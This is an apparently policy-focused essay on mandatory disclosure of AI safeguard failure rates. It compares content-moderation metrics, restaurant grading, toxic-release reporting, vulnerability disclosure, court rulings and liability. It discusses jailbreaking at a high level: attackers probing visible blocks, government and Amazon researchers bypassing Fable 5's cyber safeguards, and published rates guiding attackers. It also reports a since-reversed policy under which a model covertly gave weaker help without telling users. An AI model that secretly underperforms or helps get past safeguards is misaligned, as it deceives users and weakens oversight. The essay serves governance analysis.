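In Barnett's invented example, 80% of views are in the lowest-risk group, where 0.05% are violations, and 1% are in the highest-risk group, where 5% are violations. The overall violation rate, summed across all five groups, is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.20%. The riskiest 1% of views contributes a quarter of that total, so it makes sense to sample it heavily. Sampling 4,000 views a day this way gives a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, which a simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to match. One day's estimate is still rough, but averaging 91 daily estimates gives a quarterly margin of error of about 0.01 points, which matches the margin YouTube reports on a rate of 0.18%.

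A chatbot developer could sample conversations in the same way. The result would not quite be a residual failure rate, though, because prevalence has a different denominator. It divides failures by all traffic, not by the cases that called for safe handling:

prevalence = share of traffic that calls for safe handling × residual failure rate

OpenAI's forecast of 20 mental-health violations per 100,000 replies measures prevalence, the share of all replies that are violations. The model would be mishandling 2% of the replies that call for special care if they made up one in 100 of the total, and 20% if they made up one in 1,000. A developer that published only prevalence could appear to improve just by gaining users who wanted help with spreadsheets.

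### What the platform figures leave out

The companies measure themselves against their own rules. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that YouTube's rate excludes spam and will rise if its guidelines expand to cover a new kind of content. Changes in labelling also affect the rates. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training for the reviewers who label the sample. It plans to use AI for this measurement in its next reports, which could shift the figures again.

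The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* raises a more serious doubt about Meta's published figures. In January 2025 Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically. Facebook's removals fell by 79%, yet the reported prevalence of hate speech hardly changed. The institute argues that either Meta had been removing huge amounts of material that no one would have seen, or the metric misses much of what people do see. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct that month, which could be another explanation, because some posts would no longer have counted as violations. Outsiders cannot use the published percentages to distinguish between these explanations.

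The institute also objects to reporting the rate per view. It calculates that Australian Facebook users see about 577,000 pieces of hateful material per 100,000 people each year, or nearly six each, which sounds very different from a small fraction of 1% of views. Both figures can be accurate. A rate per view shows how well the filter works relative to its load, while a rate per person is closer to how people think about crime or disease.

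An average can also hide where the harm falls. In 2018 Facebook set up an outside group of experts to review its metrics. According to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019), the group found the metrics reasonable but recommended breaking prevalence down by region. It also wanted measures closer to crime statistics, which count victims as well as offences.

Outside reviews of the figures have also been limited. Google paid for Barnett's study, and he judged the sampling method without seeing YouTube's data or code or evaluating its reviewers. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes a review that went further, in which an auditor examined whether the company had calculated its metrics accurately. But accurate calculations don't establish that the rules or categories were right. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta's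 platforms were harmful to children. Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reports that the allegations included a failure to disclose how prevalent content about teen suicide was, although Meta had by then been publishing prevalence figures for years. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by American states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes terms under which an independent auditor will have access to company data and publish summaries of its findings.

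The voluntary system also stayed small. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) could identify only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as platforms that publish the prevalence of policy-violating content. Pinterest measures it daily, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), but keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

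It is also unclear how much publication improved the platforms. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* announced in 2021 that the rate had fallen by more than 70% since 2017. YouTube had tracked the rate privately throughout that period before making it public, so publishing it cannot have caused the fall. This is better evidence for requiring companies to measure failure rates than for requiring them to publish them. Facebook reported a drop of almost 50% in hate speech prevalence after it began publishing that figure, but there is no similar platform that did not publish its figure to compare it with.

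### Restaurant grades and toxic releases

Better tests of publication come from other industries. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade, based on their hygiene inspections, to display at the entrance. Cities within the county made display mandatory at different times, so Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie could compare restaurants that had to show a grade with those that did not yet have to. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), they found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and concluded that grading had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

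The finding on illness has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), with better hospital data and a second source on reported illnesses. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness there was due to fall anyway. They ran the same test on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent effect. The findings that scores rose and customers responded still stand. But inspectors assign the scores, and after the reform many restaurants scored just above the cut-off for an A, so some of the rise may reflect generous marking.

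The other standard example is the US Toxics Release Inventory. After the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, Congress required large manufacturing plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. The government published the first figures in 1989, and reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first data came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

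Those studies support the idea that publicity creates pressure, but the size of the effect on pollution is uncertain. Every plant covered by the law had to start reporting at once, so there is no comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may also have reduced releases. Plants need not report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount, so a plant that drops just below the threshold appears to have cut its releases to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared companies' reports with government air monitors in 2006 and found that the large reported drops did not always match the measured concentrations.

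Companies respond to mandatory disclosure, at least in the figures they disclose. The evidence that disclosure made people healthier or the air cleaner is much weaker.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared such systems in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and ranked restaurant grades among the most effective, twelve years before the re-analysis of the illness data. In their account, disclosure works through a cycle. People must receive the information when they are making a decision, in a form they understand, and be willing and able to choose differently because of it. The company must then notice the change in their choices and find that reducing the risk is its best response. The parties must also broadly accept the measure used.

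AI developers meet the later conditions best. They watch their users closely and would notice if customers left. They can also act quickly, since a new system prompt may be enough to cut failures sharply. But a mandate would also have to cover over-refusal, or developers would find it easiest to lower their failure rates by making their systems refuse more requests.

The conditions on the user's side are harder to meet. Customers see a restaurant's grade on the door, while they can still walk away, but few parents will read a long system card before a teenager opens an app. A standard figure in the app store would reach more of them. Businesses that buy access to a model are more likely to read disclosures, since they have staff who compare suppliers and reasons to fear lawsuits. Both groups can switch developers fairly easily, but they lack a measure that is comparable across developers.

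For weapons, the cycle fails earlier, because the likely victims are not customers and cannot protect themselves from a biological attack by choosing a different chatbot. The toxics inventory suggests that publicity can still work in such cases, since people who live near a factory rarely buy its chemicals and much of the pressure came from investors. But publishing failure rates carries a risk that publishing pollution figures does not, because an attacker could use them to pick the weakest model.

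## The case for telling regulators but not the public

Developers could reduce that risk by sending detailed failure data to government and giving the public a summary. People who favour this arrangement agree with supporters of full publication that developers should measure how often their safeguards fail, but they disagree about who should see the results.

### Who would see what

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this case in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Their framework would share information with government, other developers and vetted outside experts, but not with the general public. Government would receive everything, including details of upcoming training runs. The other developers and experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, such as the results of attack tests and accounts of near misses. A developer would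 have to file its own reports to get its competitors' reports, which could omit the filing company's name.

Besides security, Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously, because bad results might damage their reputations or help someone sue them. They suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a similar split for models that developers use for their own research and operations. They think companies can describe how they train a model to behave well without revealing specific weaknesses. They consider details of classifiers and monitors more sensitive, so they would give the public a high-level account and share the details with regulators and trusted evaluators.

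A more recent proposal, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), covers jailbreaks that outside researchers discover. It calls for developers to open proper reporting channels now and for an independent clearinghouse to take over later. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which also proposed testing models with and without their safeguards. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak and notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the weakness before the researcher could describe it in public, and the full prompts would stay private even then. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how severe they were and how long the fixes took, which would tell customers a good deal about a developer's safeguards.

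### What an attacker learns from a number

Attackers could use published failure rates to decide what to try and when. If a developer reports a high failure rate for chemistry, or for requests in Swahili, attackers know which subject or language to start with. A jump in the rate after an update would suggest that a safeguard has weakened and that old methods may work again.

How much published failure rates help an attacker depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts in one category and 4% in another, either category would suit the attacker, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who has seen the figures will use only the weaker category and need 25 attempts on average, while one who has not can alternate between the two and will need about 40. Saving 15 attempts means little to someone whose program can send thousands. But if the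 developer bans the account after ten attempts, seeing the figures raises the chance of at least one success from about 22% to 34%. Real attackers open new accounts and improve their prompts, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the security argument for withholding the figures from the public is strongest where account monitoring works well.

A failure rate also tells attackers much less than a description of the test behind it, which could show which disguises or conversation lengths a safeguard handles badly. A successful prompt would give them something to copy. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, makes the same distinction. Since July 2025, it has announced which product is affected within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, but it withholds the technical details until later. Willis (2025) describes the announcement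 as an alert that does not show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

An overall failure rate is like one of those alerts, because everyone already knows that every safeguard lets some cases through. A table that breaks the rate down by subject, language and type of disguise becomes more like a blueprint with each row. This creates a conflict, because the language breakdown that the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms helps Maltese speakers by showing how well the safeguards work in their language, and an attacker would want it for the same reason.

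Developers don't seem to think rates for broad categories are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, gave rates for cybersecurity and biology. But OpenAI chose which figures to release, and a law would also cover the ones it would rather withhold.

Government testers have gone somewhat further. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute posted about his team's attempts to break its cybersecurity safeguards. The team needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days the jailbreak sometimes worked on multi-step tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The post gave the results and how long they took, but not the method. Skilled attackers could learn from it that a few days' work might succeed, which is more encouraging than a percentage, but they would still have to do that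 work themselves.

### Anthropic's hidden safeguards

Anthropic tried a different kind of secrecy with the same model. It disclosed in Fable 5's system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with developing the most advanced language models, without telling the user. In cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, users saw a notice when a less capable model took over. Anthropic estimated that the hidden measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The backlash began within hours and included complaints from AI safety experts who usually side with the company (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

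Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, and this had let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company now called that "the wrong tradeoff". It chose visible safeguards even though it acknowledged that they are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

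Visible safeguards help attackers, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When a request is visibly blocked, attackers know that the wording failed and can keep changing it until they get past the block. If the safeguard silently weakens the answer instead, they cannot easily tell it from an ordinary poor answer. A developer who uses a visible safeguard therefore has to make it cover a much wider range of requests. Mowshowitz still thought the hidden version was worse, and would accept a visible safeguard that fired ten times as often, because people whose requests had never triggered a hidden one would suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd.

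The episode supports part of the security argument, since hiding how a safeguard responds to each request makes it harder to defeat. But it is weak evidence against publishing rates. Anthropic had put its 0.03% estimate in the system card from the start, and it hid the signal on individual requests, which is far more useful to an attacker than an average. Many users didn't believe the estimate and had no way to check it. Users might also tolerate more secrecy in a safeguard against biological weapons than in this one, which restricted AI development and so was easy to see as protection against competitors.

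### The reply from computer security

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers have generalised this into a warning against relying on secrecy, and by that standard a safeguard that could be undermined by publishing its failure rate was never good enough. But a classifier has no exact equivalent of a key. Its developer can keep its internal settings secret, but attackers learn a little from every visible response about the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows, and the developer cannot change that boundary as easily as an army changes a key.

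*New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) contrasts the engineers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the military's "loose lips sink ships", and uses a model to explain how both can be right. Secrecy is most useful against a first attack. It loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, unless the defender keeps changing the defence. People who attack chatbots can do all of this easily, so secrecy about a chatbot's weaknesses will tend to lose its value quickly. Anthropic's hidden safeguard would have slowed attackers' learning by making each attempt less informative.

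Computer security also has a long record of deciding when to publish. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the software's maker first and to the public later. For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let makers set the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero then set a deadline of 90 days, after which it publishes whether or not a fix exists. According to Google Project Zero (2019), in a page updated in July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline, and one maker's response time had improved by 40%.

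Project Zero was judging its own policy without a comparison group, so the deadline may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the record supports giving AI developers the details first, while also suggesting that private reporting works poorly unless publication will eventually follow.

AI developers have mostly adopted private reporting without the deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but only from researchers who sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement even covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, but its newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting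 flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reporting flaws.

### Flaws that cannot be fully patched

Unlike most software makers, a company that runs its own chatbot can deliver a repair to every user at once. Project Zero began its early alerts because fixes for phones and other devices often existed long before people installed them, a delay that hosted chatbots don't have. But if a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot repair the copies that other people already hold.

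But a repair to a safeguard is usually less complete than a software patch. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), within weeks the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, a side effect that software patches rarely have. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and accepts that software flaws are easier to find and patch.

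The lesson from software may therefore not transfer. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication favours defenders if an adequate defence is possible, and does less harm if attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway. Software flaws often meet these conditions, but the paper warns against assuming that AI research does. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic, and reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

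These arguments concern techniques. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, reflects them. It gives a technique the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted person keeps it confidential, and Anthropic may raise the overall rating if a fix is unlikely soon. By that logic, the harder a jailbreak is to fix, the longer the technique should stay secret.

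A failure rate summarises many weaknesses, most of which the developer has not identified, so no single repair would make it safe to publish. A law could instead set a fixed delay, such as three months, to give the developer time to respond to a sudden rise before attackers learned of it. A delay would offer little protection against the use of a weakness that lasts for years. But attackers would have years to find such a weakness themselves, and keeping the rate secret for that long would mainly withhold it from customers.

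### Weapons requests and people in crisis

The proposals for tiered disclosure were written with attackers in mind. Kolt and colleagues give worked examples from cybersecurity and biology, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Neither proposal explains why developers should not tell the public how often their chatbots mishandle conversations about suicide.

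People in crisis are usually not trying to defeat a safeguard, and learning that a chatbot responds badly in 2% of conversations with people in crisis would not help them cause a bad response. Some people do disguise a request for a suicide method as fiction or research, and publishing a disguise that worked could put them in danger. Publishing real conversations could also expose the people who wrote them. These are good reasons to withhold examples, but they don't apply to the failure rate.

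The case for keeping failure rates confidential is strongest for weapons, where attackers have a motive to compare models and the public can do little with them. The security argument hardly applies to self-harm, and parents and schools can use a failure rate for self-harm to choose a safer product.

Child sexual exploitation is an intermediate case. Offenders may use published failure rates to find the weakest model, but parents need to know how well a product protects their children. Developers could publish an overall rate and give regulators the detailed breakdown.

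### What confidentiality costs

Private disclosure can work well when the government has capable testers. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute had non-public access to OpenAI's biological safeguards and found more than a dozen weaknesses. Both teams could examine the systems themselves, which is much better than receiving a table of results from the company.

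Many regulators will get only the table. For instance, neither of the California offices that receive incident reports and referral counts exists to test AI models. Kolt and colleagues want the agencies that receive reports to have secure storage, technical skill, legal authority and independence, a combination they call a "new 'muscle'" that governments still have to develop. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate its risks if no outsider has the access to check. Publication would let academics, journalists and rival developers check the figures for inconsistencies, though it wouldn't give them that access.

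Collecting the data in one place is also risky, because a file of every developer's unrepaired weaknesses would be a valuable target for thieves. Project Zero generally shares its reports only with the software's maker, partly because wider sharing under an embargo has increased the risk of leaks and slowed repairs.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to notice regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. Agencies that are short of both will benefit, but they may come to depend on a company whose safeguards they have to judge. If the results stay private, outsiders cannot tell whether that dependence has made the agencies lenient.

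Secrecy can also hide regulators' excessive severity. After the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 reached the US government, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and argued that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies intervention. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Its customers lost access for almost three weeks and had no public evidence to help them judge whether Anthropic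 or the government was right.

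## The case against a disclosure mandate

Two groups of critics doubt that mandatory disclosure should be the law's main tool. Many trade associations think it does harm. A coalition of safety and consumer groups thinks it is too weak unless government also sets limits and enforces them.

### Penalising the careful developer

Suppose two companies' chatbots each mishandle 2% of conversations with people in crisis. One company pays clinicians to reread a large sample, and they spot 90% of the failures, so it reports 1.8%. The other uses a cheap automated grader that spots 30%, so it reports 0.6%. A parent comparing the two would pick the second company, although the chatbots are equally safe. The careful company would also look worse each time it improved its graders, much as Meta's reported rate of nudity on Instagram rose after it trained its reviewers better.

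A law could prevent this by making every developer use the same test and grader. But legislators may then choose a crude measure, which is hard to change once it is in a statute. California's count of crisis referrals is an example. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without any plan. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources, so the failure would not appear in the operator's count.

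An agency could instead set the method and revise it as models change. This would answer much of the objection if the agency had the expertise to do it well.

### What the trade associations said

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to disclose a failure rate, so the industry's objections to those bills apply only partly to a mandate that would. In a letter opposing SB 53, Business Software Alliance (2025) called the bill "extremely prescriptive" but also complained that its definitions gave developers no measurable threshold. Requiring a failure rate would help with the lack of a measurable threshold, but it would make the law more prescriptive.

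The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, argued that the RAISE Act's reporting bureaucracy would distract from existing work on risk. It also expected vague rules on incidents to produce too many reports, and short deadlines to pull staff away from fixing the problem. It gave the example of an employee who gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. Legislators later narrowed that part of the definition of an incident to cases that lead to death or injury. Publishing a failure rate each quarter would still take staff time, but nobody would have to decide within days whether an event was reportable.

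American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* warns of "crushing costs on startups". This concern has a statistical basis for failure rates, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of failures in the sample and hardly at all on the size of the company. To estimate a rate of one failure in 10,000 conversations to within about 20%, a developer needs to find roughly 100 failures, which means checking about a million randomly chosen conversations. A company with a billion conversations a month would have to check only 0.1% of them, while a startup with a million would have to check every one. Sampling risky conversations more heavily, as YouTube does with videos, would reduce the burden but not remove it.

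Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and SB 53's strictest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has objected to that approach too, complaining that both states' bills focused on large developers and ignored the risks from smaller developers' models. A legislature cannot satisfy both complaints. An exemption also does real harm if teenagers prefer small companion apps with weak safeguards.

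In an earlier letter, CCIA (2025) objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models, especially models that anyone can download. It argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and the engine explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine's maker. A reporting duty could respect that distinction by covering only services that developers run themselves.

The industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank often sceptical of technology regulation, also favours some reporting. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends that policymakers focus on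 transparency, targeted safeguards and help for parents. She supports SB 243's crisis protocols and yearly referral reports, though she thinks the bills that contain them have other flaws. She objects to warning labels, which she says most users ignore, and to broad legal duties to prevent harm. She doesn't propose that developers disclose a failure rate, but her paper offers little support for the case against reporting.

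### Whether a state can compel the figure

In June 2025 the trade association NetChoice asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued, among other things, that the bill violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to speak by making them describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm.

The most relevant ruling concerns AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media platforms to send the state's attorney general a report twice a year. Each platform had to state whether and how it defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism, misinformation and harassment, and describe its policies on them. It also had to give statistics for each category, such as how many posts it had flagged, how many it had acted on, how often people had viewed those posts and how many appeals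 had succeeded. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

X, formerly Twitter, sued, and a district court refused to block the law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision and ordered a preliminary injunction against the category provisions, including the statistics. The result depended on how strictly the judges examined the law. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision (1985), a government can fairly easily compel commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The appeals court held that the category reports were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, the companies had no economic motive for making them, and they would reveal a company's opinions on disputed questions, such as whether a post about election fraud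 is misinformation.

The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. California did not argue that AB 587 met that standard. The court did not decide whether the state could require platforms to file their terms of service and describe how they enforce those terms. California settled the case in February 2025 and gave up enforcing the category provisions.

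A mandate to disclose failure rates should hold up better in court than the one requiring those reports. A failure rate measures how a company's own product performs, and the court accepted that warnings on retail products can be commercial speech. The judges also distinguished AB 587 from a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" on moderation but did not mention controversial topics. A failure rate can also avoid controversy, since few people dispute that a chatbot should not give a child a method of suicide.

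But AB 587 required statistics too, and the court blocked that requirement along with the one for definitions because both used the same categories. A failure rate also depends on a judgement about what counts as unsafe. A rate for extremism or harassment would raise nearly the same problem as AB 587, though a rate for help with nerve agents would raise it much less. The state could write the definition, so that a developer reported its score on the state's test without giving its own opinion. That might not be enough, because the judges objected to making companies recast their practices in the state's language. They also rejected the idea that information becomes commercial just because customers might use it.

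A law limited to a few concrete harms and a fixed test would therefore have a much better chance than one that covered everything in a developer's usage policy. It might even be legally safer than some existing duties. According to AEI, the same court blocked a California requirement in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that platforms report on the risk of exposing children to harmful material. Such a report requires an opinion about what might happen, and SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk are closer to that than a measured failure rate would be.

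It is uncertain how courts would rule on a disclosure mandate. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) observes that the Supreme Court has increasingly signalled that it will treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial, which would bring in the more lenient *Zauderer* test. The Ninth Circuit took a different approach, but its rulings do not bind courts in New York. AB 587 also required the attorney general to publish the reports, so the case does not settle whether a state could require a confidential filing.

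### A published rate as evidence

If a company publishes its failure rate, plaintiffs may later use the figure against it in court. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT builds users' trust and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the product does these things. She alleges deception, so her accusation depends partly on the difference between what the company told customers and what it knew.

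Florida had sued OpenAI in June. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings and released ChatGPT knowing it was harmful, according to Catenaa's *OpenAI Probed by US State AGs on Wide Range of Topics*. Florida also sued Sam Altman personally. The state's consumer law can apply to executives who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, as The Innovation Attorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

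A published failure rate would make it easier to prove that a developer knew its safeguards would sometimes fail. A plaintiff could multiply OpenAI's forecast of 20 replies per 100,000 that break its mental-health policy by the number of replies, and argue that executives knew to expect thousands of failures. Because every safeguard fails sometimes, that knowledge alone would not win the case. The plaintiff would still have to prove deception or carelessness and, in a claim for injury, that the chatbot's reply contributed to the harm.

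A published failure rate could also help the defence, because the company can point out that it never told customers its safeguards always worked. OpenAI said in its response to the eight states that "no system can be perfect", and a specific number would be better evidence of candour. But a rate in a long technical report does little to warn a 14-year-old who never reads it, and a warning usually doesn't excuse a danger that the company could have removed cheaply. If the company advertises its product as safe but reports frequent failures in its system card, the rate mostly helps the plaintiff.

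Silence doesn't protect companies either. The allegations against Meta in New Mexico included failing to disclose how common content about teen suicide was. Plaintiffs can usually demand internal measurements once a case is under way, and regulators can ask for them sooner. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into chatbots' effects on children. The commission ordered companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor those effects.

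The risk of litigation therefore gives companies a reason not to measure failures, since nobody can demand a figure that doesn't exist. A mandate would require every company it covered to measure them. If lawmakers worry that companies will respond by measuring badly, they can limit how plaintiffs use the reports. Congress did this for roads, because states feared that lists of dangerous junctions would help crash victims sue them. Federal law keeps data that states compile for certain road-safety programmes out of such lawsuits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2003. Similar protection for AI developers would encourage honest measurement, but families who sue over a death would lose useful evidence.

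### Binding limits and independent audits

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They argue that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want government, rather than companies, to set enforceable safety standards, and independent bodies to carry out mandatory audits. They also ask Congress to let states go further than any federal law.

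Several signatories had pushed for disclosure. FAR.AI had proposed that developers report test results with and without safeguards, and Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53. They still support transparency but no longer think it is enough. If a developer publishes a 10% failure rate and loses few customers, it can carry on, because no rule prohibits a rate that high.

The letter does not specify a standard. Regulators could set a maximum failure rate on a given test and bar release until the model passes. This would settle what a bad result means, but it would depend on the same measurements as disclosure, and errors in them would matter more. It could also require large tests. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 representative cases with no failures. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. Regulators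 could instead require particular safeguards, such as a crisis protocol, which are easier to check but can become outdated.

The Business Software Alliance called mandatory audits premature when it opposed SB 53. It argued that auditors had no uniform standards to apply and that giving them access to models and customers' data would create security and privacy risks. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. The security and privacy risks are real, but the lack of standards is partly a reason for government to write some, as the signatories want.

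### A duty of care

Another approach is to impose a legal duty of care. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Allie Maloney, proposes one that would require chatbot companies to prevent and reduce reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would have to show that they had taken care by testing their products for child safety and publishing the results. Disclosure would still be required, but as evidence of whether a company had met this wider duty.

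American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm that it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a better crisis response would cost $1 million a year and remove a 10% yearly chance of a $50 million loss. The expected saving is $5 million, so the company should have adopted it. A failure rate helps to estimate P but doesn't supply it, because most bad replies do not lead to an injury and nobody knows what share do.

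Under the formula, a company's failure rate also matters less than how easily the company could have lowered it. Anthropic's instructions for its consumer site cut harmful responses about elevenfold in one test. An operator that left out comparable instructions would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care, whatever its failure rate.

Ambrose considers such duties vague. She predicts expensive, frivolous lawsuits, and expects companies to protect themselves by making it harder for users to find helpful material on suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* similarly warns that regulatory pressure could make people less candid with chatbots about their distress. A court could also treat needless refusals as a failure of care, but people refused help by a chatbot would rarely know what they had missed or be able to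 prove an injury.

A duty of care also depends on companies being able to pay damages. Character.AI, whose companion chatbots families have linked to teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Maloney notes that its technology will probably remain in use under licence. The damage from a biological attack could exceed any developer's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards would be a weak substitute for a limit before release.

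### Whether anyone would use the figures

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, have long argued that mandatory disclosure fails almost everywhere. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they examined several hundred disclosure statutes from three American states, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding, and reviewed studies of whether such laws work. They concluded that disclosure depends on too many unlikely successes. Lawmakers must choose the right information and describe it clearly, companies must collect and present it properly, and customers must then notice it, understand it and use it well. If there were six such steps and each succeeded 80% of the time, the process would work only about a quarter of the time.

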